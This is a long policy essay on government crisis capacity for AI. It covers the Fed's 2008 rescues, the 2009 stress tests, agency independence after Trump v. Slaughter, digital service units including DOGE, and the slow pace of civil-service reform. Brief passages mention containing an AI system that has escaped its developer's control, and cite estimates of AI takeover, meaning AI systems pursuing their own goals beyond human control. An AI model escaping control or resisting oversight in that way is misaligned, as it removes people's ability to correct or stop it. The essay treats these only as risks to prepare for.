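A day later the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover losses on mortgage investments and couldn't find the cash its customers were demanding. In return the government took a stake of almost 80 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Congressional reports and other resources* lists two restructurings of the AIG rescue, in November 2008 and March 2009. The Fed acted within a day but hadn't worked out how much help AIG would need.

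### Why the Fed still needed Congress

A loan helps a bank that is short of cash, but it does little for a bank that has lost more than its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, because it adds to what the bank owes. By mid-September many investors feared that large banks were in this position, and the Fed had no power to give those banks capital.

On 20 September the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and American shares fell by nearly 9 percent that day. The Senate passed a revised version on 1 October, and the House passed it on 3 October. The process took thirteen days, which was very fast for Congress but slow compared with a loan arranged overnight.

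The resulting Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) was flexible enough for the Treasury to change its plan. Within two weeks of the vote, the Treasury announced that it would put $250 billion into banks as capital instead of starting by buying their bad assets. The law also let the Fed start paying interest on the deposits banks held with it three years earlier than scheduled, which helped it lend much more without losing control of interest rates.

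Elected governments aren't always slower than central banks. Britain announced a bank rescue on 8 October 2008 and committed £37 billion of capital to three banks five days later. A British government with a parliamentary majority doesn't have to win over a separate legislature as an American president does.

### The 2009 stress tests

By early 2009 investors still didn't know which American banks could survive a deeper recession. From late February to early May, the Fed and two other bank regulators examined the 19 largest bank holding companies at the same time. Fed chairman Bernanke said in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) that these firms held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. More than 150 examiners, analysts and economists worked on the tests.

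Each bank estimated its losses and earnings over two years under the same two economic scenarios. In the harsher one, unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010. Supervisors challenged the estimates, compared them across banks, and worked out how much capital each bank would have left. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets and $8 billion of common capital from shareholders. If it loses $9 billion on loans and earns $4 billion, it has $3 billion of that capital left. Supervisors wanted common capital to be at least 4 percent of risk-adjusted assets, so this bank would have to raise another $1 billion.

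According to headlines collected by the research blog beSpacific on 7 May, losses could reach $599 billion, and ten firms together needed $75 billion of new capital. All of them except GMAC, a car lender, raised what they needed without more help from the Treasury.

The stress tests depended on money that Congress had already approved. GAO explains that they belonged to a part of TARP that offered government capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough privately. Without that money, announcing that a bank was short of capital might have started a run on it. European regulators tested their banks in 2010 with weaker government backing and passed the main Irish banks, yet Ireland needed an international rescue a few months later.

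The American tests can easily get too much credit. Share prices had started to recover in March, two months before the results, and the Fed was buying large amounts of bonds at the same time. The harsh scenario wasn't especially harsh, since unemployment in 2009 was slightly worse than it assumed. Dugan (2009), who led one of the three regulators, cautioned that the exercise was neither a test of solvency nor a prediction.

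The best-known scholarly defence of the overall response is *How the Great Recession Was Brought to an End* (2010), by the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi. They estimated that without the response, American output in 2010 would have been about 11.5 percent lower, with 8.5 million fewer jobs. They attributed most of that difference to financial measures, including TARP, the stress tests and the Fed's purchases, and less to tax cuts and public spending. Their model was based largely on data from calmer periods, and they compared the response with doing nothing, which no government would have chosen. The estimate supports the view that acting was much better than not acting, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the Fed's independence or skill.

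### What the supervisors missed

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable, and it blamed regulators as well as banks. By 2007 some large investment banks had only $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3 percent in the value of their assets could wipe out that capital. These firms borrowed short-term to make long-term investments, as ordinary banks do, but without ordinary banks' deposit insurance and close supervision.

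The Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, oversaw the five largest US investment banks through a voluntary programme. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly dealt with savings banks, supervised AIG as a whole. Firms could often influence which agency regulated them, much as steamboat owners had once picked the most lenient boiler inspector along their route.

The agencies also left existing powers unused. Since 1994 the Fed had been able to set rules against abusive mortgage lending by any lender, but it didn't issue broad ones until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. The Commission considered this a central failure. Its four Republican members dissented. Three thought the majority had blamed too many things and paid too little attention to the credit bubble in other countries, and the fourth mainly blamed federal housing policy. Countries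 with different regulators did have similar crises, but that doesn't excuse the American agencies for overlooking weaknesses in firms they supervised.

Some of the failures were in ordinary administration. After depositors ran on the British bank Northern Rock in 2007, an internal review by its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, found too few staff assigned to the bank and weak oversight by their managers. In the United States, the Treasury launched a programme in 2009 to help 3 to 4 million homeowners get cheaper mortgages. By the end of 2010, the panel overseeing TARP expected the programme to prevent only 700,000 to 800,000 foreclosures. The Treasury relied on mortgage companies to process applications, and they often lost documents or had little reason to cooperate. These cases support general reform better than the Fed's emergency loans do, because the failures were in hiring,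 management and routine processing.

### The dispute over Lehman

Officials later said that the Fed couldn't legally have saved Lehman because the firm didn't have enough good collateral. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), the economist Laurence Ball reconstructs Lehman's finances and argues that it had enough collateral for a loan that would have kept it open for weeks, long enough to find a buyer or wind down in an orderly way. He also finds little evidence that officials examined the collateral closely before deciding not to rescue the firm. But in 2013 the economists William Cline and Joseph Gagnon had concluded that Lehman was deeply insolvent and that AIG was in a better position.

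Both sides have to value assets that almost nobody was buying, so the solvency question may never have a clear answer. Ball's point about the missing analysis is harder to dismiss, because if the decision really depended on the collateral, someone should have recorded what it was worth. The Commission also criticised the government for rescuing Bear Stearns, letting Lehman fail and then rescuing AIG, and said this inconsistency made the panic worse.

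### How much should unelected officials decide?

The rescues were also hard to justify to the public. Unelected officials chose full payment for AIG's trading partners, which included some of the world's largest banks, while millions of Americans lost their homes.

Paul Tucker ran the Bank of England's market operations in 2008 and later became a deputy governor. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he argues that a legislature should give power to an independent agency only under strict conditions. The agency's goal should be clear, and the public should broadly agree on it. Politicians should have a reason to give up control, as they do with interest rates, which they may be tempted to cut before an election. The agency's tools should be likely to work, and it shouldn't make large choices about who gains and loses.

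Controlling inflation meets these conditions fairly well, but rescuing particular firms doesn't. Tucker would still let central banks act in emergencies, but he wants legislators to decide in advance how far they may go, and elected politicians to decide what happens beyond that point.

Congress had already limited the Fed's emergency lending in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under the act, the Fed can use section 13(3) only for programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, and the Treasury secretary has to approve each one. The Fed may not lend to insolvent firms or set up a programme to save one company, so it couldn't repeat the Bear Stearns or AIG loans in the same form. It must also report to Congress within seven days of authorising the lending. Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who helped lead the 2008 response, have since argued that such limits could leave the government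 too weak in the next crisis.

Early evidence from Covid-19 suggests that requiring one accountable politician to sign off needn't cause much delay, at least when that politician agrees with the central bank. In March 2020, the Fed reopened its lending to securities dealers and started buying companies' short-term debt within days, with the Treasury's approval.

An AI authority would have difficulty meeting Tucker's conditions. Legislators haven't agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable, and shutting down a widely used model would hurt some businesses and help others. A narrow task, such as containing an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, would fit the conditions much better than a general instruction to make AI safe.

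### Could an AI authority act like the Fed?

The Fed's speed in 2008 depended on at least five advantages, and AI authorities have only some of them.

It had legal powers it could use without a new law. The nearest equivalent in 2026 is the European Commission's AI Office. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one, with fines if it refuses. Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute can give comparable orders.

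All three bodies have some expert staff, though far fewer than the Fed. The Fed also avoided many of the usual problems with federal hiring, because it funds itself and sets its own salaries. This complicates the case for general reform, since the Fed was one of the most capable parts of the American government in 2008 partly because Congress had exempted it from the ordinary rules.

Bank examiners also had a legal right to see confidential records, which made the stress tests possible. But the Fed knew much less about Lehman and AIG than about the banks it supervised. The EU has a similar right of access for AI models, while the American and British institutes depend largely on companies' cooperation. In the cryptography case of December 2026, the US government learned of the weaknesses because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to report them.

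No AI authority has a tool that works within a day as reliably as an emergency loan. This is partly because a failing bank wants the loan and will accept harsh terms, whereas an AI developer may fight an order to shut down its most valuable product. The Fed could also create as much money as it needed, but nobody can instantly create a way to find every copy of an escaped AI system.

The Fed also knew its foreign counterparts well. Central bankers had met regularly in Basel for decades, and on 8 October 2008 six central banks cut interest rates together. AI institutes from several countries formed a network in 2024 and have tested models jointly, but they have no arrangement like the central banks' swap lines for giving each other immediate practical help.

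### Can an American AI regulator still be independent?

Even if Congress gave a new AI regulator all these advantages, it probably couldn't stop the president from dismissing the regulator's leaders at will. For 90 years the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to require a good reason, such as neglect of duty, before a president could dismiss the heads of some agencies. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom President Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission.

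The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court treated issuing binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing on the government's behalf as executive powers. Presidents can therefore probably fire the leaders of dozens of agencies with these powers at will, and an AI regulator would almost certainly need at least one of them. The ruling didn't settle whether presidents can also directly remove lower-ranking officers, or how it affects career officials' job protection.

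The Fed is so far the only exception. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the protection of the Fed's governors because of a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the country's founding. Congress probably can't use this exception by placing an AI regulator inside the Fed. In a footnote, the majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed extra regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

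The exception may not fully cover what the Fed did in 2008 either. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that the justices didn't say whether a president can dismiss the heads of the regional banks, one of which made the Bear Stearns loan. Justice Barrett, who dissented, also asked whether all of the Fed's existing regulatory powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy. One of the powers in doubt is bank supervision, which produced the stress tests.

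The dispute over Lisa Cook, the governor in that case, continues. President Trump tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court kept her in office because she hadn't received proper notice or a chance to respond, but it left the president free to try again. The White House then set up a committee of three Trump appointees to consider the allegations. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that in November Cook declined to attend the committee's December hearing, and that her lawyer called the process a façade for a decision already made.

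An agency might not respond more slowly to a crisis if the president could fire its head. The president could always dismiss the Treasury secretary, yet the Treasury moved quickly in 2008, and the Fed could act quickly mainly because it had the legal powers and the money. Independence matters more when officials have bad news to report. Investors might not have believed the stress tests if they had thought a president could fire officials who said a favoured bank was short of capital. For the same reason, the public might doubt an AI regulator that declared a politically connected company's model safe.

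Congress still has other ways to limit a president's control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote that includes someone from the minority party, before an agency can act. But it warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all. These safeguards might make an AI regulator harder for a president to misuse, but they might also leave it without enough votes when it needs to act.

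## What did government digital units achieve, and why were they easy to close or repurpose?

Britain and the United States have tried to improve public services by hiring small central teams of technologists. These digital service units build or repair systems such as benefits websites, and some have helped in emergencies, so they resemble the general capacity that a funder worried about AI might want to support. But governments can lose this capacity quickly. In early 2025 the Trump administration closed one of the two main American units and turned the other into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which set out to cut spending and staff.

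### Britain's Government Digital Service

The British government set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 inside the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the others. In October 2012 GDS launched GOV.UK, a single website that replaced two large older ones and later absorbed most departments' sites. It also worked with departments to redesign 25 busy services, including voter registration.

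GDS could build things itself and also had influence over spending. Departments needed the Cabinet Office's approval to spend large sums on technology, and GDS could object to contracts that looked too big or too long. The journalist Ball (2026) writes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that GDS had considerable early success but relied on the Cabinet Office's power to make reluctant departments comply.

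In 2017 the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reported that GDS estimated the savings from these controls at £1.3 billion over five years. These savings are hard to check because nobody knows what departments would otherwise have spent. If a department asks for £50 million and gets £35 million, the £15 million difference may not all be a saving, because a department that expects a cut may ask for more than it needs. The auditors credited the controls with driving change but found that GDS had struggled to redefine its role as it grew.

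GDS's clearest failure was Verify, a system for proving identity online. GDS had expected 25 million people to use Verify by 2020. The National Audit Office found in 2019 that only 3.6 million had signed up and that fewer than half of attempts to verify someone succeeded. GDS had also cut its estimate of the financial benefits by about three-quarters. When Covid-19 caused a surge in benefit claims in March 2020, many applicants had to wait in a long online queue to use Verify.

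GDS did better with another emergency job that month. In four days it built a website where people at high medical risk could register for food deliveries and other help. The health service took weeks to identify everyone who qualified, partly because patient records were in separate systems. Even a good digital team couldn't fix years of poor record-keeping in a few days.

### The rescue of HealthCare.gov

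The American units grew out of the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health-insurance website. Only six people enrolled on the day it opened, 1 October 2013. Powner's GAO testimony, *Digital Service Programs* (2016), lists the website among several federal technology projects with large cost increases and delays.

The White House brought in a handful of engineers from technology companies to work with the existing contractors. Nobody could see which parts of the system were failing, so the engineers first set up monitoring. They then held short daily meetings to decide which faults to fix next, and asked whoever understood a problem to speak, whatever their rank. The government also put one contractor in charge of the others and bought more computing equipment.

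By 1 December the teams had made more than 400 fixes. Pages that had taken about eight seconds to respond in October took less than one, and the share of requests ending in an error fell from about 6 percent to under 1 percent. The site was working more than 90 percent of the time, up from 43 percent in early November. By the end of the first enrolment period, more than 5 million people had chosen insurance plans through it.

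The visiting engineers deserve only part of the credit, since contractors did most of the repairs and the White House gave the work its full attention. But the repair effort is probably the best example of a digital team improving a government's response to an emergency. It took two months, which would be fast enough for a wave of unemployment claims but much too slow for a cyber attack that spreads in hours.

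### 18F and the US Digital Service

In 2014 the Obama administration created two permanent units to do similar work. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for other agencies, set up 18F in March. The US Digital Service followed in August, inside the White House budget office. The US Digital Service's *2016 Report to Congress* (2016) lists HealthCare.gov first among its high-priority projects, ahead of immigration and veterans' disability claims.

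Both units recruited designers, engineers and product managers, often from private companies, and sent them in small teams to agencies that needed help. They used an exemption from competitive examination to avoid the slow hiring process that had nearly kept Jack Cable out of the Pentagon. Powner reports that 18F had 173 staff by March 2016 and had hired 162 of them through the exemption. Most recruits to the two units could stay for two years, with an option for two more.

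The units were funded differently. GAO's *Information Technology* (2021) explains that 18F charged agencies for its time and was supposed to cover its costs, though it lost $3.2 million in fiscal year 2020. The Digital Service had its own budget for core work, so it could choose urgent projects and help small agencies that couldn't pay. An agency whose systems have just failed shouldn't have to negotiate a fee before it gets help. In 2021 Congress gave the Digital Service an extra $200 million, partly to deal quickly with technology emergencies.

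The Digital Service had already done some emergency work. Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016) reports that it helped stabilise a State Department database during a several-week outage in 2015. In January 2022 it helped launch the website that let American households order free Covid tests.

There is little evidence about the units' overall effect. GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016) surveyed the managers of 32 projects that 18F had worked on and 13 that the Digital Service had. Of the 26 managers who rated 18F, 23 were satisfied, as were all nine who rated the Digital Service. The survey measured clients' satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether the public got better services or whether a contractor could have done the same work.

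GAO also found that the Digital Service had measured progress on only one of its goals. The budget office agreed at first that it should set better measures, then said in 2022 and again in 2024 that it would do nothing further. The Digital Service preferred to report on individual projects, which is reasonable for a team that fixes very different problems. But this left it with little independent evidence of its value when it later needed defenders.

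The units had few resources for the size of the problem. In fiscal year 2021 the Digital Service planned to spend about $18 million and 18F about $35 million, while federal agencies spent more than $100 billion on technology. Turnover stretched the units further. Replacing people every two years took so much effort that 18F started moving to terms of up to eight years in 2019. The two units also wrote overlapping guidance for agencies without properly coordinating it.

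Some supporters of this work make a more basic criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* argues that digital teams spent a decade launching good services inside broken institutions, sometimes in spite of them. Its example is Direct File, a free online tool for filing federal taxes that 18F and the Digital Service helped build. The tool worked, but the tax agency didn't change, and the Trump administration later dropped it. The Recoding America Fund, which Pahlka helped start, tries to change the underlying rules instead.

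### How the Digital Service became DOGE

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order renaming the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) explains that the order moved the unit out of the budget office and made it a separate part of the president's office. The order also created a temporary organisation inside the unit, due to end on 4 July 2026, and required every agency to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, usually including an engineer, a lawyer and a personnel specialist.

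The order gave DOGE some goals similar to the old unit's, such as modernising software and enabling systems to exchange data. Later orders gave it a part in cutting staff, regulations, contracts and grants. Elon Musk, who led the effort without formally running the unit, promised savings of up to $2 trillion.

Few of the Digital Service's staff stayed for long. In February the administration dismissed about 40 of them, and 21 more resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to damage government systems. The Digital Service had reported 230 people in August 2024. For fiscal year 2025, the administration reported the equivalent of 49 full-time employees, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the second measures hours worked over a year. On 1 March the GSA closed 18F overnight and told its roughly 90 remaining staff that their work was not critical.

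DOGE had a much larger effect on the rest of the workforce. More than 2 million federal employees got an email offering paid leave if they agreed to resign later in the year. Close to 140,000 accepted, according to *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026). *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration’s agenda* (Fowler, 2025) cites a personnel-office figure of about 317,000 departures by the end of 2025. That figure includes people who would have retired or left anyway, and agencies later rehired hundreds of dismissed workers.

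DOGE's defenders argue that an outsider was needed to ask why government spends what it does. A White House spokesperson told Bogardus and Waldman that the president had made significant progress in making government more efficient. Ronald Sanders, a former senior personnel official, agreed that outsiders can ask hard questions, but thought DOGE also needed career officials who knew where the real waste was. Musk has called the effort "a little bit successful" and said he wouldn't do it again.

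DOGE also had at least one success, in the kind of work the old Digital Service might have done. For decades the government processed federal employees' retirements on paper and stored the files in a Pennsylvania mine. By 2011 the personnel office had cancelled a third attempt to automate the work, after spending about $231 million on it. DOGE engineers built a website to replace the paper forms, and in June 2026 the office announced that it would stop sending paper to the mine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). The job took longer than the engineers had hoped, and the old records are still being digitised.

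### What did DOGE save?

In July 2026, DOGE's "Wall of Receipts" web page listed $110 billion in savings from almost 30,000 contracts, grants and leases. Including other categories, DOGE claimed $215 billion, only about 3 percent of one year's federal budget. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of the $110 billion was wrong and much of the rest lacked evidence.

DOGE's method could also overstate savings. DOGE said it calculated a contract's savings by subtracting the money already committed from the most the contract could ever be worth. If an agency signed a contract worth up to $10 million, committed $3 million and then cancelled it, DOGE would count $7 million as saved, even if the agency had expected to spend at most another $1 million. GAO could match only 27.5 percent of the claimed contract savings to this method.

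The page listed every contract as terminated, but government records showed full or partial terminations for contracts making up only 43 percent of the claimed savings. Contracts making up another $27.4 billion of the claimed savings had not ended, although agencies had reduced some of them. DOGE listed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for technology support at more than 700 military medical sites. That figure stayed on the page even after defence officials explained the work and DOGE agreed to leave the contract alone.

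GAO examined 21 defence and health contracts and found that agencies had taken back $77.8 million. DOGE had claimed $5.7 billion in savings for two of those contracts alone. Agencies also reduced the maximum value of some contracts, which may avoid later spending, but in several cases they then paid for the same work another way. DOGE also understated savings in at least one case, claiming nothing for a Covid contract from which the health department recovered about $50 million. For grants, GAO couldn't verify the method behind 96 percent of the claimed savings.

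Total federal spending rose in the year after the cuts, mainly because DOGE barely cut the largest programmes, such as Social Security and Medicare, which only Congress can change. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that supports the federal workforce, estimates that the administration's cuts cost the economy more than $165 billion. That total includes the lost benefits of cancelled grants as well as severance, legal costs and rehiring, so it can't be compared directly with DOGE's claimed savings. It also depends heavily on how much good the grants would have done.

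The loss of particular people and programmes may matter more for crisis preparation than either total. Health organisations in Africa said American aid cuts had hampered the response to an Ebola outbreak. The Agriculture Department had to build up its response to screwworm, a livestock parasite, after cutting staff. Elizabeth Linos, who studies public management at Harvard, told Bogardus and Waldman that DOGE would make it harder to persuade the next generation of talented people to work in government.

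### Access to data and the court cases

DOGE staff sought access to some of the government's most sensitive databases, including Social Security records on every American, living or dead, to look for fraud. The Inquirer reports that they didn't find the fraud Musk had claimed. The administration has since combined data across agencies for other purposes, especially immigration enforcement. Fowler reports that at least some of these efforts wrongly flagged US citizens.

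Unions, states and campaign groups sued. In March 2025 federal judge Ellen Hollander blocked DOGE's access to personal Social Security data. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE use the data while the case continued, and in August an appeals court removed similar limits at the Treasury, the Education Department and the Office of Personnel Management. In January 2026 government lawyers admitted that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration hadn't approved.

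The government then tried to end the Social Security case, arguing that DOGE would soon cease to exist. On 26 June 2026 Judge Hollander refused, comparing DOGE to a company that can't escape responsibility by going out of business. The administration says everyone from DOGE has left the agency, but the plaintiffs say two senior officials there were part of DOGE or helped it.

This is awkward for reformers, who also want agencies to share data more easily. Connected records would help officials pay unemployment claims quickly or find people at high medical risk, but they would also help someone who wanted to use the state against opponents. Better administration might therefore make power easier to concentrate.

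GAO had little success finding out who had worked for DOGE. It identified 206 people with positions in the president's office between January 2025 and January 2026, at least 128 of whom had left by the end of that period. The president's office didn't provide training records or financial disclosures, and ten of 25 agencies supplied the information late or not at all. Nine agencies gave details of 64 people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training and 38 had filed financial disclosures. Some of the others may have completed the training or filed disclosures elsewhere.

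### Why was one order enough?

No law established the US Digital Service. In a court filing that GAO quotes, its acting administrator said that the renamed unit took its structure and authority from the president's order and had "no independent statutory basis". Obama had created the original unit without asking Congress to define its work, so Trump could change its purpose without asking Congress either. GSA had set up 18F by an internal decision and could close it the same way.

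Repairing other agencies' websites is useful, but almost no law requires the government to have an office for it. This also made digital units a target in February 2025, when the president told agencies to concentrate their job cuts on offices whose work the law didn't require.

Their staffing made the units even easier to change. Temporary appointments helped them hire quickly, but a government can replace most of a team within a few years, without dismissing anyone, by letting those appointments expire. Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama’s Tech Teams* (2016) describes a hearing, early in the units' history, at which lawmakers asked whether a unit could last if its private-sector recruits kept leaving.

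A law would have helped, but probably less than reformers hope. It could have defined the Digital Service's purpose and given its staff or clients rights they could enforce in court. But Congress had established the Education Department and the foreign-aid agency USAID by law, and Fowler reports that by the end of 2025 the administration had effectively eliminated USAID and much of the department. Moving technologists into a department doesn't fully protect them either. The Pentagon's digital team became independent of the US Digital Service in 2019, yet nearly all its staff resigned in the spring of 2025.

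### How GDS lost its powers and got them back

No law establishes GDS either, and British prime ministers can rearrange departments even more easily than American presidents. But no government has closed GDS or given it a completely different purpose, though it has lost and regained powers.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) lost its main political supporter when Francis Maude left his job as Cabinet Office minister in May 2015, and its founding director left a few months later. In 2018 the government moved responsibility for data policy to the culture department. In 2021 it gave a new office the job of setting digital strategy and standards and checking departments' technology spending, which left GDS mostly running shared products such as GOV.UK. A Labour government moved both bodies to the science department in 2024 and merged them in January 2025, so GDS got much of its old role back.

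That arrangement lasted 18 months. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that it wasn't yet clear where GDS would go. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) placed it in an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The government says GDS will keep modernising public services from there. Ball is doubtful, because the culture department has traditionally had little influence over larger ones. One consultant told him that no work would get done before September or October while officials found out who they worked for.

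GDS probably survived these moves because departments depend on what it runs. Closing GOV.UK would cause trouble for millions of people on the first day, whereas 18F mostly worked on other agencies' projects and then left. 18F and the US Digital Service had also built Login.gov, a sign-in service that many agencies use, and it kept running after 18F closed. Good design is only part of the reason GDS survived, since no British government of the period tried to cut the state as DOGE did.

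### Which successors could help in an AI crisis?

DOGE's temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, but the US DOGE Service still exists and is recruiting. The White House asked Congress for $35 million for it in April, and its acting administrator says it is largely continuing the old Digital Service's work. In principle it could again send engineers to a failing agency, but it is now much smaller, and after the fights over data, agency staff might hesitate to give it access to their systems in an emergency.

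President Trump created the National Design Studio in August 2025, and it has about 100 people. Its leader is Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb who worked on the retirement project for DOGE, and several other former DOGE staff have joined him. The studio redesigns government websites and has worked on a drug-pricing site and the new food pyramid. After a biological attack or mass layoffs, it could probably put clear instructions or an application form online within days, but its work so far doesn't suggest that it could repair the databases behind the form. Like DOGE, it is a temporary organisation set up by executive order.

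The personnel office launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring engineers into agencies for two years, with a planned first group of about 1,000. If it reaches that size, it could be more useful than either of the others, because its recruits would already know their agency's systems when something went wrong. They could help find weak cryptography or keep an unemployment system running. But many will be early in their careers, and the two-year terms would cause the same kind of turnover that troubled 18F.

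Britain's closest equivalent is the Incubator for AI, which the government set up in 2023 to build AI tools for public services. The unit says it has about 60 people, most of them hired from outside the civil service. *How to build an AI team in government* (Wani, 2026) summarises a draft playbook, which Wani helped write, on how the unit works. The playbook recommends that governments pay technologists well, give them difficult and important problems, and mix ambitious projects with smaller ones that win support. Wani says poor data can be the biggest obstacle to using a tool more widely, because health records are fragmented and most old council records aren't digital.

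He roughly estimates that one of the Incubator's AI engineers costs £163,000 to £178,000 a year, including pension and overheads, compared with £198,000 to £308,000 for a consultant from a large firm. The consultant may be easier to drop when the work ends, but the engineer's knowledge stays in government for the next project, until the engineer leaves. Former Incubator staff now work at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

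Wani calls the Incubator a success, and its most promising tool could cut the time for most planning decisions from eight weeks to four, though that is a forecast from someone close to the project. The think tank Re:State is less optimistic about British efforts in general. Its paper *The Scaling State* argues that promising digital and AI projects too often stay isolated because of how government handles funding, purchasing and responsibility. It cites an official review in which only one in five people surveyed thought the funding model worked for digital services.

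In an AI crisis, the Incubator's engineers could quickly build tools to sort reports or process a surge of claims, and they understand AI systems better than most officials. But none of these units, British or American, has the legal power to make a company shut down a model, and none specialises in containing a model that has escaped. Britain's AI Security Institute has more relevant expertise in containment, and since July 2026 it has been in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. The Incubator went to the culture department, according to Tom Loosemore, a GDS co-founder whom Ball cites. The officials running the response would therefore have to borrow its engineers from another department, which would be much quicker if ministers had agreed beforehand who could call on them.

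## Can civil-service reform pay off before transformative AI arrives?

Two ministers could agree in an afternoon which department may borrow a team of engineers, but changing how a whole civil service hires people takes much longer. The time between paying for a reform and seeing it improve what government can do is the payoff lag. A reform with a ten-year lag will come too late for a serious AI crisis that arrives in three years. If the crisis comes in 25 years, a later government may already have undone the reform.

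### How long have earlier reforms taken?

Britain's best-known civil-service reform took 16 years. In 1854 Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan recommended that the government choose officials by open competitive exam instead of patronage. Many politicians resisted because they liked having jobs to give away. In 1855, after failures to supply the army in the Crimean War embarrassed it, the government set up a commission to test candidates, but departments still decided whom to nominate. Most departments opened their jobs to general competition only in 1870, and the Foreign Office and Home Office stayed out at first.

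Reform came much faster to the service that governed British India. Parliament ended patronage there in 1853 and the first open exam took place in 1855, so it was clearly possible to have exams running within a couple of years. The home reform was probably slower because it took appointments away from ministers and their friends, whereas the Indian reform took them away from the directors of the East India Company.

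In the United States, Congress passed the Pendleton Act in January 1883, 16 months after President Garfield died from being shot by a disappointed job-seeker. Exams began the same year but covered only about a tenth of federal jobs, rising to a little under half by 1900 and about 80 percent by 1930. Presidents could add posts by order, and outgoing presidents often did so to protect their appointees. The reform reached post offices in the first 23 cities quickly, and delivery errors there later fell, but much of the government waited decades to be covered.

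Even when the rules are settled, hiring is slow. The average federal hire took about 100 days in fiscal year 2023, against the personnel office's target of 80. An agency that got money for a new team on the first day of a crisis would typically wait more than three months for recruits, unless it used the emergency exceptions. Meeting the target would shorten that wait by about three weeks.

The longest estimates come from research on poorer countries. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, combined three sets of ratings into a scale from 0, typically Somalia's score, to 10, typically Singapore's. They called a state strong if it scored above 6.5, roughly Uruguay's level, and calculated how long each of 102 developing countries would take to reach that level at its pace since 1996. Of the 49 weakest states, 36 had falling scores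 and would never reach it. Only three would reach it within 90 years, and all three were rebounding from a very low point. Bangladesh, which scored 3.26 and gained 0.013 points a year, would need nearly 250 years.

Andrews and colleagues stress that this is arithmetic, not a forecast. Some of the data also measures countries only relative to each other, so a government can improve without its score rising. Still, Pritchett (2025) says that a 2020 update found little change. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) had already concluded that short programmes to build administration in fragile states were unlikely to show real success.

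These calculations give reason to doubt that any grant could raise the general quality of a government within a few years. They are a poor guide to how long a hiring reform would take in Washington or London, because they concern whole states that started far behind. A single organisation can also improve much faster than the state around it. India, for example, put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 while its schools and clinics still struggled with basic tasks.

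### How soon might transformative AI arrive?

Some of the shortest recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback. He later led AI safety work at the American institute that became CAISI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them.

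In an interview published a week later (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than people at almost everything. He thought the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He put the three-year risk near 50 percent if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

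Christiano was speaking only for himself, but his judgements are informed, and he has explained what changed his mind. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. If a few rich companies need that long to secure their own computers, a government department with older systems is unlikely to be quicker.

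Recent experience is a reason to take short AI timelines seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

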